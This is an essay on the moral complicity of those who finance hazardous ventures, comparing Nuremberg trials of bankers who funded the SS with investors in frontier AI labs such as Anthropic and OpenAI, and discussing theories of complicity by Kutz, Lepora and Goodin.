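# Complicity and the financing of hazardous ventures, from wartime banks to frontier AI labs

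## What complicity is and who finances frontier AI

Complicity is responsibility for being involved in a wrong that someone else commits. The familiar cases are criminal, such as the getaway driver or the friend who lends a gun, but the idea also extends to customers, employees, voters and investors. People who finance a dangerous enterprise are a difficult case because they often don't share its aims or help run it, and if they had kept their money, someone else might well have financed it instead.

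Martin Sandbu, who writes on business ethics, gives the example of a skilled burglar who leaves jail without the money for his tools: lock picks, a crowbar, quiet shoes and a bag for the loot. He offers an acquaintance two ways to finance the tools, which he keeps in either case. She can lend him the money, and he will repay it with good interest in three months, after he has had the summer to work. Or she can buy a stake, and he will take a reasonable salary out of whatever he steals and give her the rest.

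Suppose she finances the burglar. She does not break into any houses and may never learn whose silver he stole. Most people will still think she has done something wrong, but it is surprisingly hard to say what. Her money may have made the burglaries possible, although the burglar's cousin might have lent him the same amount the next morning. She also stands to profit, and she knew the crowbar was for burglary. It is even harder to say whether the loan is better or worse than the stake, and Sandbu admits that his own intuitions about this are weak.

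### Principals, accomplices and three kinds of responsibility

The burglar is the principal, the agent who commits the wrong. His backer is a secondary agent, who has a part in his wrong without committing it herself. If she had climbed through the window with him, she would be a second principal and would answer for burglary, not for complicity in it. A man who learns of the break-in a year later and doesn't care has contributed nothing to it, and many philosophers would not call him complicit. Some define complicity as requiring at least a potential causal contribution. The broader definition leaves that open, since philosophers disagree about whether people can be complicit in a wrong they did nothing to help.

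In finance, the principal is usually a company or a state, and the secondary agent is a financier, meaning anyone who supplies capital to a venture or holds a financial claim on it, including donors, lenders, shareholders and funds. A large company with many thousands of shareholders differs greatly from one burglar with one backer. It is closer to the cases in the philosopher Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000), which concerns how individuals relate to harms that flow from social, economic and political institutions. Kutz argues that such cases are hard to account for in both leading traditions of moral philosophy: Kantian ethics, which judges people by the principles they act on, and consequentialism, which judges acts by their results.

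Complicity is derivative, meaning that it exists only if the principal does something wrong. A lender who makes the same loan on the same terms to a locksmith, who buys the same crowbar, has done nothing wrong. If the burglar takes the money but decides not to break in, the lender is not complicit in a burglary, although the lender may deserve some criticism for having been willing to fund one. Complicity depends on the wrong itself rather than on the principal's guilt. If a gang has threatened the burglar's children, people may excuse him, but the break-in still wrongs the householder, and a person who knowingly paid for it can still be complicit.

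People who fund a frontier AI lab, a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, can be complicit only if the lab itself does wrong. Critics usually allege that the lab wrongs other people by exposing them to a risk of harm without good enough reason, whether or not the harm ever follows. The labs reject that description. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term benefit. If Anthropic is living up to that purpose and the risks it takes are justified, its investors are not complicit, however much they knew or invested. If the critics are right,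 there is still the question of how much responsibility the investors bear for the wrong.

"Responsible" has several senses, and arguments about investors tend to confuse them. It can mean that a person is blameworthy and deserves criticism, resentment or punishment. It can mean that she has a duty to repair, by making good some of what the victims lost. It can also mean that she has a duty to stop, by withholding further help or trying to prevent the next wrong. A person can be responsible in one of these senses without being responsible in the others. Suppose the burglar told his backer he was opening a locksmith's shop, and she had no reason to doubt him. Nobody should blame her. But once the police explain that her interest payments came from burglaries, she may well owe that money to the householders, and she certainly shouldn't lend to him again. Now suppose she knew everything, but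 a neighbour's dog chased him away before he could break into any house. She is open to blame, but there is little or nothing to repair.

The gravest harms that people fear from frontier AI lie in the future, so the duty to stop matters more than it does in a dispute over an old oil spill, for example. A duty to repair is also of little use against human extinction, the worst of these harms, because nobody would be left to compensate.

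A backer might be tied to the wrong on any of five grounds. On a causal view, her money helped to bring it about, and Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin have worked out a way to grade how much such help adds. On Kutz's view, she intentionally took part in something that she and others were doing together, whether or not her own part made a difference. On a delegation view, which Sandbu favours for shareholders, the principal wrongdoer acts on her behalf, so the act is partly hers. The fourth ground is benefit, where she gains, or stands to gain, from a wrong. The fifth is association, where a close enough tie to a wrongdoer implicates her even if she neither caused nor intended anything.

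### How money reaches a company

Investors who buy a company's shares or bonds from other investors give the company no money. In a later version of Sandbu's story, the burglar raises money from hundreds of strangers instead of a single backer. He sells them slips of paper that promise the bearer either fixed interest or a cut of the loot. The first buyers pay for his crowbar. Then one of them sells a slip to somebody else for a cent. The new holder has the same claim on the burglar as the old one, but the cent went to the seller, not the burglar.

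Primary capital is money that goes to the company itself, through new shares, loans or bonds. In a secondary purchase, an investor buys an existing share or bond from another holder, who receives the money instead of the company.

| Form | What the financier gets | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|
| Donation | No claim on profits, though sometimes influence or a board seat | To the recipient, usually a nonprofit |
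| Venture round | New shares in a private company, at a valuation that the company and its investors agree | To the company, apart from any part that buys out earlier holders |
| Strategic investment | Shares or notes, for a firm that also does business with the company | To the company, though some may return to the investor as payment for supplies |
| Loan | Repayment with interest, and normally no share of the profits | To the company |
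| Bond | A promise like that of a loan, in pieces that holders can trade | To the company at first issue; after that, to whoever sells the bond |
| Public offering | Shares that anyone can afterwards trade on an exchange | To the company for new shares, to existing holders for any that they sell |
| Secondary purchase | An existing share or bond, with the rights that go with it | To the previous holder |

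Real deals are more complicated than the table. Amazon, for instance, invested in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 in return for convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can later exchange for shares (Technopolis News, *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO*, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026) calculates that, under the final terms, notes with a face value of $6.2 billion convert into about 1.84 billion shares, worth about $152.8 billion at the price Anthropic set for its public offering in November 2026. Because of a cap on Amazon's ownership, only some of the notes converted at the offering, so Amazon is currently both a shareholder in Anthropic and a lender to it.

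The chip designer Broadcom has a less conventional arrangement. It has committed to take up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic, and according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, none of that financing can be provided in cash. The notes take the place of rent that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom for computing equipment. Interest, normally at 9% a year, is added to the debt every quarter. Anthropic receives no money, but it can use the chips now and pay later, so for most purposes the arrangement works like a loan.

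A clean case of secondary purchase comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It allowed current and former employees to sell up to $30 million of their shares each. More than 600 of them did, for $6.6 billion in all, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* relays. The buyers became owners of a piece of OpenAI, and their money went to the staff. (Resale is not irrelevant to a company, since people will pay more for new shares if they know they can get rid of them.)

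Public offerings combine primary and secondary sales. When Anthropic's closed on 20 November 2026, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Existing holders sold about 23.6 million of those shares and received roughly $2 billion, while the other $91.6 billion went to the company (Anthropic, 2026). After the offering, almost all sales are secondary. The stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A person who bought from another investor at that price paid $28.50 a share more than the offering price, but none of the money went to Anthropic.

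### What OpenAI and Anthropic have raised

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment from three companies, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Amazon committed $50 billion. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, committed $30 billion each. Other investors later brought the round to about $122 billion. By early October the three companies had paid in full, and their share was still around 90% of the round, according to 凤凰网's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. SoftBank has invested about $64.6 billion in OpenAI in total, for a stake of roughly 13%.

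OpenAI then raised more money. On 7 November, Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, put the new round at $11 billion. Five days later, CNBC reported $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That brings the two rounds of 2026 to about $137 billion. OpenAI has said it plans to list its shares too, but as of early December it is still private.

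Anthropic has raised more than that, and from a wider set of people. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the registration statement, puts the total raised before the public offering at $141 billion. Two private rounds in 2026 account for about two-thirds of it: $30 billion in February, at a valuation of $380 billion, and $65 billion in May, at $965 billion. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic still had $131 billion on hand, so it had spent little of what investors gave it.

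The November offering added the $91.6 billion. On the same day, Anthropic sold another $26.0 billion of new shares in a private placement, to buyers it chose itself. All seven buyers are suppliers. Google and Nvidia paid $10 billion each, and the rest came from Microsoft, the chip companies AMD, Broadcom and Micron, and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Their shares carry no votes while they hold them, except where the law requires it. Together the two sales brought Anthropic about $117.6 billion before fees, more than four-fifths of everything it had raised before, and took its lifetime total to about $259 billion.

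Much of this money comes from companies that expect to get some of it back as payment for their services. Anthropic has pledged to spend over $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over the next ten years, Technopolis News reports. Cape Fear Advisors, citing the final prospectus, reports that Anthropic has also committed about $125.2 billion in rent to Broadcom over five years and at least $47.2 billion to Microsoft by mid-2033. Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is about three times what investors have given the company in total, so most of it will have to come from sales or further financing.

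The suppliers also invest in competing labs. Amazon is the largest investor in OpenAI's February round, and after the public offering it owns 14.6% of Anthropic. Nvidia has put $30 billion into OpenAI and $10 billion into Anthropic. Google, which develops its own frontier models and competes with both labs, holds 13.4% of Anthropic. Such holdings give little reason to think that these companies want any particular lab to win.

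Twenty-two banks, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, handled the sale of Anthropic's shares for a fee, the underwriters' discount, of about 56 cents a share, or about $630 million in total. Institutional investors such as funds ordered about $400 billion of stock before Anthropic set the price, according to a CNBC report cited in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026). That was more than four times the amount finally on sale, so many of them must have received less than they asked for, and if any one fund had stayed out, others were ready to buy its share. Since 19 November, anybody with a brokerage account has been able to buy the stock too.

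In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about dangers that include AI systems going rogue and people using AI for mass destruction. Seventeen days later, as The New Republic points out, the company raised its $30 billion. Investors who have heard AI's builders describe these dangers can hardly claim they weren't warned, though whether the warnings show that building it is wrong is a separate question.

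## Bankers at Nuremberg and whether knowledge is enough

An investor who has heard an AI company's own warnings knows something about the harm her money may help cause. Philosophers disagree about whether such knowledge can make her complicit, or whether she must also want the wrong to happen. After the Second World War, American military tribunals at Nuremberg faced much the same question about several bankers and industrialists. They had lent or given money to the SS, the Nazi organisation under Heinrich Himmler that ran the concentration camps, or had handled its loot. The judges did not find that any of them wanted what went on in the camps.

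### Rasche's loans to the SS

Karl Rasche sat on the managing board of the Dresdner Bank, a large private bank, from 1935 to 1945 and became its spokesman. He was one of 21 defendants in the Ministries trial, most of them government officials. According to the tribunal's *Judgment* (1949), his bank lent "very large sums of money" to SS enterprises that used camp inmates as workers. The prosecution spoke of millions of reichsmarks, but the judges gave no total.

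The judges found that Rasche knew what the money was for, reasoning that bankers don't make loans of that number and size without finding out. They then considered whether it is a crime to lend to someone who will use the money in enterprises that exploit unlawful labour. They compared the bank to a merchant who supplies a builder, knowing that the finished house will serve an unlawful purpose. They wrote that a bank sells money or credit as other merchants sell their goods, that it doesn't become a partner in the borrower's business, and that the interest is merely its gross profit. Such a loan "may well be condemned from a moral standpoint", but they were not prepared to say that it violated international law, and they acquitted him.

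Later in the same judgment, however, on a separate charge of taking part in the slave-labour programme, the judges called the evidence that Rasche knew what was happening in the SS enterprises "very unconvincing". They also doubted that he was one of the people at the bank who really decided on the loans, most of which were short-term and secured. They acquitted him again. The two findings about his knowledge may be consistent if Rasche knew that the borrowers used prisoners but not where the prisoners came from or how they were treated. The judges did not consider prison labour unlawful in itself. Still, people who cite Rasche as the banker who knew are relying on only one of these findings. The moral question is most interesting if he did know, so the argument below assumes that he did.

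The tribunal convicted Rasche of looting and of membership in the SS (Ramasastry 2002, *Banks and Human Rights*). It cleared him over the loans and his bank's gifts to Himmler.

### Two donors and a central banker

In December 1947, a different panel of judges had convicted two men for giving money to Himmler. Friedrich Flick owned a large industrial concern, and Otto Steinbrinck had been one of its leading executives. Both belonged to Himmler's Circle of Friends, a group of businessmen and officials, and each contributed about 100,000 reichsmarks a year. In a sworn statement posted on the Mazal Library's website, Flick estimated his payments from 1936 onward at 800,000 to 900,000 reichsmarks and said they were meant for cultural purposes.

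Both men argued that they had not known what they were supporting, but the judges rejected this defence. In the text reproduced in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal Volume VI*, they wrote that each man had given Himmler "a blank check" and that some of the money had certainly gone to maintain the SS. They thought it "immaterial whether it was spent on salaries or for lethal gas".

The same judges accepted that neither man approved of the SS's atrocities and that both had played only a small part in its crimes. Flick had sheltered one of the conspirators in the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler. The two men donated partly to protect themselves, since a rich man who stopped giving might attract Himmler's attention. The judges counted all this in mitigation, but not as a defence. Flick received seven years, a sentence that also covered slave labour and plunder. Steinbrinck, whom the judges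 also convicted of belonging to the SS, received five, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi War Crimes Trials*.

Emil Puhl, the vice president of Germany's central bank, the Reichsbank, stood trial alongside Rasche. In the summer of 1942 he arranged for the bank to receive valuables that the SS had taken from people it murdered in the camps. The *Judgment* lists foreign currency, jewellery, watches, spectacle frames and gold from teeth. An employee counted 76 deliveries, and the bank credited the proceeds to the German treasury through an account in an invented name. The judges found that Puhl knew from the start that the goods were loot from camp inmates, although he probably learned about the dental gold only later. They also thought the business was "probably repugnant to him", but they convicted him and sentenced him to five years.

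Puhl had also been involved in an October 1939 loan of 8 million reichsmarks to an SS company set up to use camp labour. The judges acquitted him on that charge, mainly because the bank's president, Walther Funk, seemed to have made the decision. They added that nothing showed Puhl knew at the time that the camps held foreigners. Whether the prisoners were foreign could matter to a court applying international law, but it makes no moral difference, because forcing a German prisoner to work in a quarry is no better than forcing a Polish one.

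| Defendant | What he did | Limits on the use of the money | Did the judges find that he knew of the wrong? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasche | Loans to SS enterprises | Went to particular businesses | Yes on one charge, no on another | Acquitted on both |
| Rasche | His bank's gifts to Himmler | None | No | Acquitted |
| Flick and Steinbrinck | Gifts to Himmler | None that the judges accepted | Yes | Convicted |
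| Puhl | Loan to an SS company | To expand the use of camp labour | Not that the camps held foreigners | Acquitted |
| Puhl | Handling loot from the camps | Not applicable | Yes | Convicted |

Rasche's bank, partly at his insistence, made large yearly payments to a fund at Himmler's personal disposal, much as Flick did. The judges in Rasche's case saw no evidence that he knew of any unlawful use of the fund, while those in Flick's case rejected the plea of ignorance. The comparison is imperfect because the judges and the evidence were different, but knowledge is the obvious difference between the two outcomes.

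Knowledge cannot explain why Flick was guilty and Rasche, if he knew, was not. One might have expected the opposite result, since Flick's money went into a general fund and nobody could say what it bought, whereas Rasche's bank lent to particular businesses where prisoners were working. The judges who acquitted Rasche thought lending was a different kind of act.

In 2009, in a suit against the oil company Talisman, a US appeals court drew another lesson from Rasche's acquittal. It took the case to show that an accomplice must have the purpose of helping the crime, and that knowledge alone is not enough. Bartov, Bazyler and colleagues (2010), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Nuremberg Scholars*, told the Supreme Court that this was a mistake. They argued that the tribunal acquitted Rasche because of what he did, which was to make loans, and never asked whether he wanted to further the crimes. The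 brief supports the plaintiffs and omits the tribunal's second, more doubtful finding about what Rasche knew. But Puhl's conviction strongly supports its argument, because a tribunal that required purpose could hardly have convicted a man it believed was disgusted by the whole business.

### Is a lender like a shopkeeper?

The tribunal's reason for acquitting Rasche depends on two claims: that a banker is like a merchant, and that a merchant who knowingly supplies a wrongdoer commits no crime.

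The second claim is not true of merchants in general. In March 1946, a British military court in Hamburg sentenced two industrialists to death for supplying Zyklon B, the poison gas the SS used in the camps. Their lawyer pointed out that they had only supplied the means of killing. As Bartov and colleagues recount, the court's legal adviser replied that the prosecution had to prove three facts: that the gas had killed Allied nationals, that their firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew its purpose. Executives of another company, I.G. Farben, escaped conviction over the same gas because they believed the camps used it for delousing.

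Lending money differs from supplying poison gas. *No Complicity Liability for Funding Gross Human Rights Violations* (Michalowski, 2012), though critical of the exemption for lenders, grants that money, unlike a weapon, is never the direct means of an atrocity. Money also has many innocent uses, but this matters mainly because the supplier usually doesn't know which use is intended. A hardware dealer who sells a crowbar to a stranger can reasonably assume that he wants to open crates. If the stranger describes the burglary he is planning, the dealer can't assume that any more, and the crowbar's other uses are no longer much of an excuse.

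The first claim, that bankers are like merchants, is hard to reconcile with the tribunal's reasoning. Because bankers investigate their borrowers, the judges inferred that Rasche knew about the camp labour. A shopkeeper who is paid in cash doesn't need to investigate customers, but a lender has to wait to be repaid, so she has a reason to find out what the borrower will do with the money. She can also refuse the loan or set conditions before she hands it over.

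Some lenders investigate very little. In the transcript published online by Harvard's Nuremberg Trials Project, Funk testified that when Puhl came to him about a credit for SS factories, Funk asked only whether it was secure and whether it would earn interest. He was treating money as a commodity, as the tribunal described, and his example makes that practice harder to see as innocent.

Some banks today don't treat it that way either. *Do Banks Charge a Moral Premium* (2026) uses a global sample of syndicated loans (loans that several banks make together) and finds that banks from countries with stricter social norms charge firms in stigmatised industries significantly more interest, which differences in the borrowers' risk do not explain. Banks from countries with neutral norms charge no such premium. Charging more is an odd way to act on a moral objection, because the borrower still gets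 the money and the bank earns more from him. But these banks can clearly consider what a borrower does as well as whether he will repay.

A better argument for treating loans more leniently than gifts is that a loan usually helps the recipient less. A donor who gives 100,000 marks makes the recipient that much richer, whereas a lender who charges the market rate gets the sum back with interest and so provides only the use of the money for a while. That can still greatly help an enterprise that has to build a factory before it can put anyone to work in it, and a bank that lends millions may do more for the borrower than a donor who gives a hundred thousand a year. The difference is one of degree, which is not enough to explain why a gift should be criminal and a loan innocent.

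The SS also had other lenders. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript, Funk recalled that the credit Puhl brought to him in 1939 or 1940 had previously been with the Dresdner Bank. If one bank had refused, another might have lent the money. But a bank can contribute to an outcome that would have happened without it. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, gives the example of a motion that needs three votes and gets four. No single vote was necessary, yet each one helped to pass it. The case against a bank is even clearer, since the SS spent that bank's money rather than a rival's. The availability of another lender may reduce the bank's blame, but the bank still contributed.

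### Why it doesn't help much to earmark the money

Even if Flick was telling the truth and Himmler spent all of Flick's donations on culture, the donations might not have been harmless, because money is fungible (any mark can replace any other).

Suppose a company has $10 million and must by law build a clinic for its workers, which will cost all of it. Its directors also want to build a plant that will cost another $10 million and poison a river, but they can't afford both. A lender offers them $10 million on condition that every dollar goes to the clinic. They spend the loan on the clinic, as promised, and use the company's own $10 million to build the plant. Without the loan, the company would have built only the clinic, so the lender has in effect paid for the plant, although none of her dollars went into it.

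The condition would have worked better if the company had never intended to build a clinic. The company would then have spent its own money on the plant anyway, and the loan would have added a clinic. If it had intended to build a smaller clinic for $3 million, the loan would have freed $3 million for other things. In general, a restricted loan frees whatever the borrower would otherwise have spent on the restricted purpose, up to the size of the loan. To tell what her money does, a lender therefore has to work out what the borrower would have done without it, which the receipts don't show.

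This explains why Flick's judges did not think it mattered whether his money was spent on salaries or gas. The SS had to pay its men, so a donation that covered their wages left it more money for everything else.

Fungibility is also a problem for accusers. A government that tortures prisoners also pays nurses, and if its money is interchangeable, anyone who lends to it for any purpose might seem to be paying for the torture. Michalowski points out that it is hard to connect a particular loan with a particular killing, and equally hard to avoid blaming a lender for every crime the borrower commits. American courts have gone to both extremes. One dismissed claims against banks that had lent to apartheid South Africa because it considered commercial loans too remote from the violence. In terrorism cases, courts have treated money as especially dangerous and interpreted liability broadly.

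Fungibility doesn't really justify either position. A lender who can't say which crime her loan paid for may still know that it enlarged the budget from which the borrower pays for its crimes. How much the loan contributed to those crimes depends on how the borrower uses extra money. An organisation like the SS could be expected to use a good part of it to support its crimes, whereas a government that runs schools and hospitals may use a much smaller share that way.

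### Must the financier want the wrong?

Suppose a bank officer lends to a quarry that works prisoners to death. She acts with *purpose* if she makes the loan so that the quarry can do this, and with *knowledge* if she only wants the interest but is practically certain that the prisoners will die. She is *reckless* if she sees a serious chance that they will die and lends anyway without a good enough reason. She is in *culpable ignorance* if the thought never occurs to her but would have if she had made the inquiries she ought to have made. One way to tell knowledge from purpose is that an officer who acted only with knowledge would be satisfied if the quarry hired free workers instead and repaid her on time.

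Ignorance can also be blameless. Bartov and colleagues describe two drivers who took a group of men to a house where the men killed three Allied airmen. A British court acquitted the drivers, who said they hadn't known the purpose of the trip. A French court was stricter with the steel manufacturer Hermann Roechling, holding that the head of an organisation has a duty to know what happens in it, so his ignorance can only result from negligence. An outside lender has less control than the head of a firm and so presumably a weaker duty to inquire, but she still has some duty because she can ask questions before she lends.

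Ramasastry, writing about the lawsuits over apartheid loans, was torn but thought the law might be right to require that an accomplice share the wrongdoer's intent. She worried about how many people would otherwise count as complicit. The baker and the electricity company that supplied a concentration camp probably knew what kind of place it was, as did many others who did business with it. If knowledge is enough, all of them are complicit. It also seems unfair that a wrongdoer can turn someone's ordinary trade into a moral problem just by telling her his plans. And many philosophers think that intending a harm differs importantly from foreseeing it. A doctor who gives a dying patient enough morphine to stop the pain, knowing that it may shorten his life, is not doing the same thing as a doctor who gives it to kill him.

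Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, hold that a voluntary contribution made with knowledge or culpable ignorance is enough to give a person a case to answer, even if the person doesn't intend the wrong. They distinguish between contributing to a project and taking part in it. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to his troop's project without joining the troop, and they think a person can likewise help with a murder without becoming one of the murderers. They also deny that their view punishes people who intended nothing, because a man who signs a cheque to a killer intends to sign it, even if he doesn't intend what the killer will buy.

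They also argue that when you hand Sam a match, knowing that he will use it to kill, his bad intentions "bleed into your own". This is more an image than an argument, and it is unlikely to move anyone who thinks that people answer only for their own intentions. The Zyklon B case is harder to answer. As far as anyone can tell, the sellers' aim was to sell gas, and the firm would have earned the same money if the camps had bought it for delousing. A rule that requires purpose would clear them of complicity in mass murder, and very few people would accept that.

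The example of the doctor doesn't help Rasche much either. Philosophers who defend the distinction between intending and foreseeing usually add that the good a person aims at must be important enough to justify the harm she foresees. Relief from agony may meet that condition, but the interest a bank earns doesn't when the foreseen harm is slavery.

A knowledge rule makes the baker complicit too, but that doesn't mean he deserves much blame. His contribution was small, and if his bread reached the prisoners, he may well have done the right thing. Lepora and Goodin hold that a contribution to wrongdoing always counts against an act, but that other considerations can outweigh it. This seems to describe the baker more accurately than saying he had nothing to do with the camp. Purpose makes complicity worse, but a person can be complicit without it.

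The judges in the Ministries case also considered Karl Ritter, a diplomat whose office kept him informed about the persecution of Jews in France. They acquitted him on that point because there was no evidence that he had taken part in it. In their view, knowing about a crime makes a person guilty only if he has a duty to prevent it or object. By the same reasoning, an investor who learns what a company is doing is complicit only if she has also helped or has some duty to act on what she knows.

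### Why AI investors are in a different position

When the Dresdner Bank lent to the SS enterprises, the SS was already forcing prisoners to work in them. A banker who knew the facts knew that a wrong was taking place and that his borrower intended it.

People who buy new shares in a frontier AI lab can't know that they are financing the worst harms critics fear, because those harms have not happened and may never happen, and the companies say they are trying to prevent them. An investor can know only that the lab may be exposing other people to a serious risk. Of the four states of mind, recklessness comes closest to hers, and whether she is reckless depends on whether the risk is justified. Critics can fairly reply that if imposing such a risk is itself a wrong, that wrong is already under way, and she can be complicit in it without knowing how things will turn out. But she would need to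 know that the risk is unjustified, or be culpably ignorant of it, and even experts disagree about whether it is. A banker who knew that his borrower was using slaves could not point to any comparable disagreement.

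## Anthropic's first investors and shared aims

Nobody at Nuremberg showed that the banker Karl Rasche cared about the purpose of the SS enterprises. At least two of Anthropic's first investors were already giving money away to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, so they cared a great deal about what the company was for. If sharing a group's aims makes people more responsible for what it does, these investors bear more responsibility than a banker who only wanted interest on his loans. But the aim they shared was to make AI safe, and it seems odd to hold that against them.

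### Two who invested and one who declined

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round, in May 2021. Anthropic (2021) called itself an AI safety and research company and planned to spend the money on developing large AI systems that people could steer and interpret, through research that needs a lot of computing power. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) lists Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, among the other investors. Anthropic announced that Tallinn put in more money the following year, in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

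People often ask Tallinn why he invests in AI if it worries him so much. In a public online discussion some years later, he described his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and said Moskovitz's was similar in practice. He was open to a better policy but thought it would have to account for three things: prominent AI founders raise money easily, so venture capital firms would probably have funded Anthropic from the start if he had stayed out; he gives away more as he gets richer; and the world needs his giving more if AI advances quickly.

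*The Early Days of Anthropic*, Podcast Digest's summary of an interview with the investor Anj Midha, reports that 21 of 22 venture firms turned the company down when it was raising money. Tallinn says such firms were absent because the founders didn't want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about the risks of AI for many years, also had the chance to invest but declined. He mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans and its views on safety, and to avoid personal involvement in activities he thought increased the risk of a catastrophe. He also worried that owning a stake would bias what he thought and said about the company.

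Someone later asked Dai whether he regretted missing the return, which the questioner put at 350 times the investment. At that rate, $1 million would have become $350 million, which could pay for a lot of safety research. Dai said he didn't regret it, partly because he finds it hard to give money to anyone without worrying that it will do more harm than good. He had often regretted directing money to people in the past. Well-meaning people often make things worse, he wrote, and he gave Anthropic as an example. Another was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that used to try to build a safe AI itself when he thought it should be calling for a halt. It now calls for a halt, but he worries that it is too confident about one danger and neglects others.

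Tallinn and Dai disagree even though both think that AI could be catastrophic. Tallinn asks what his money changes, and he can't see that the world would obviously be better if he had declined. Dai also thinks about consequences, but he objects partly to taking part at all. Kutz's theory is the most developed attempt to explain why taking part should matter even when it changes nothing.

### Kutz's theory of participation

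Kutz thinks we can't understand what groups do without holding their individual members responsible. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which he regards as inhumane and militarily worthless. About 8,000 airmen took part, and if any one of them had reported sick, the city would have burned in much the same way.

Our usual ideas about responsibility seem to excuse every one of Anthropic's first investors. Smith (2014), in *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?*, sets out three principles that Kutz rejects because they excuse people in this way. Under the individual difference principle, a person is accountable for a harm only if her actions affected whether it happened. Under the control principle, she is responsible only if she could control whether it happened. Under the autonomy principle, she isn't responsible for harm that other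 people cause unless she induced or coerced them.

Each principle sounds reasonable, but together they would excuse almost any investor, as well as the airmen. If Tallinn is right that venture firms would have invested instead, Anthropic would have started without his money. He doesn't control what the company builds. He also didn't have to persuade the founders to build large AI systems, since they had left OpenAI to do that.

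Kutz replaces these principles with participatory intention, an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. Two friends plan a picnic, and one buys the cheese while the other buys the wine. Both are authors of the picnic, though each made only one of the purchases. If they leave broken glass in the park, the friend who bought the cheese can't say it has nothing to do with her.

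Their intentions also have to overlap, which means that some outcome would satisfy all of them. Smith imagines two friends who want to have dinner together, but one insists on a French restaurant and the other on a Vietnamese one. Both intend to have dinner together, in a sense, but there is no dinner that they both intend. The overlap doesn't have to be perfect, and it would be enough if both were willing to settle for an Italian restaurant.

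Other philosophers set a higher standard for acting together. Michael Bratman, for example, thinks people share an intention only if each knows what the other intends and has their own intention partly because of it. Kutz thinks this standard would excuse too many people, such as the official who does his job and asks no questions, or the members of a crime syndicate whose bosses keep them from knowing each other's work.

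Kutz's lower standard can seem harsh. In Smith's example, two men agree to paint a house, and one buys stolen paint without telling the other. On her reading of Kutz, the other man is morally tainted too, although he would never have agreed if he had known. If he had no reason to suspect anything, he may owe the owner of the paint some money, but it is hard to see why anyone should blame him.

Kutz's Complicity Principle covers both the basis and the object of responsibility. Its basis is intentional participation, so people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally take part in the wrong or harm. Its object is what the group does together, regardless of how much difference each person's part made. Under this principle, an airman who bombed Dresden is accountable for the firestorm, not only for the few buildings his own bombs hit. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*,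 suggests what this might require of him, including regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with postwar Germany. There would be something wrong with an airman who said he didn't care what happened because the same number of people would have died without him.

Kutz counts people as participants in what a group does even if they don't share its aims. An employee who works only for the salary still helps the company do what it does. In one of his examples, a company sells landmines to poor countries. Its vice president for sales has to promote the mines, perhaps by stressing how destructive they are. An engineer can think of himself as designing control modules, and a shipping clerk as sending out packages. All three participate, though none of them needs to want anyone to step on a mine. Kutz places the vice president at the core of the wrong and the clerk at its edge.

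Critics object that his principle doesn't explain this difference, because it makes everyone accountable for everything the group did. Margaret Gilbert points out that, on a strict reading, we could blame any one airman for the destruction of the city. We can use the theory to determine who took part in a wrong, but it isn't enough by itself to determine how much each of them has to answer for.

### A believer, a profit-seeker and a saboteur

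Suppose a new AI lab wrongs others by exposing them to an unjustified risk, and three investors each buy $10 million of its new shares. One investor, the believer, has the same hope as the lab of making AI safe. Another, the profit-seeker, wants to sell her shares for more than she paid. The third, the saboteur, hopes the lab will fail.

The clearest participant is the investor who shares the lab's aim of building powerful AI systems and making them safe. If it is wrong to build such systems while nobody knows how to control them, she intends the wrongful act. Her good motives don't change this, just as an airman who believed that burning Dresden would end the war sooner still took part in burning it.

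Motives can also matter in other ways. If the lab starts skipping safety tests to release a product early, the believer has a reason to object, while the profit-seeker may be pleased. The believer may also deserve less blame if she had good grounds for thinking that the lab would reduce the danger overall. She may therefore be the least blameworthy of the three, even though her participation is the easiest to establish.

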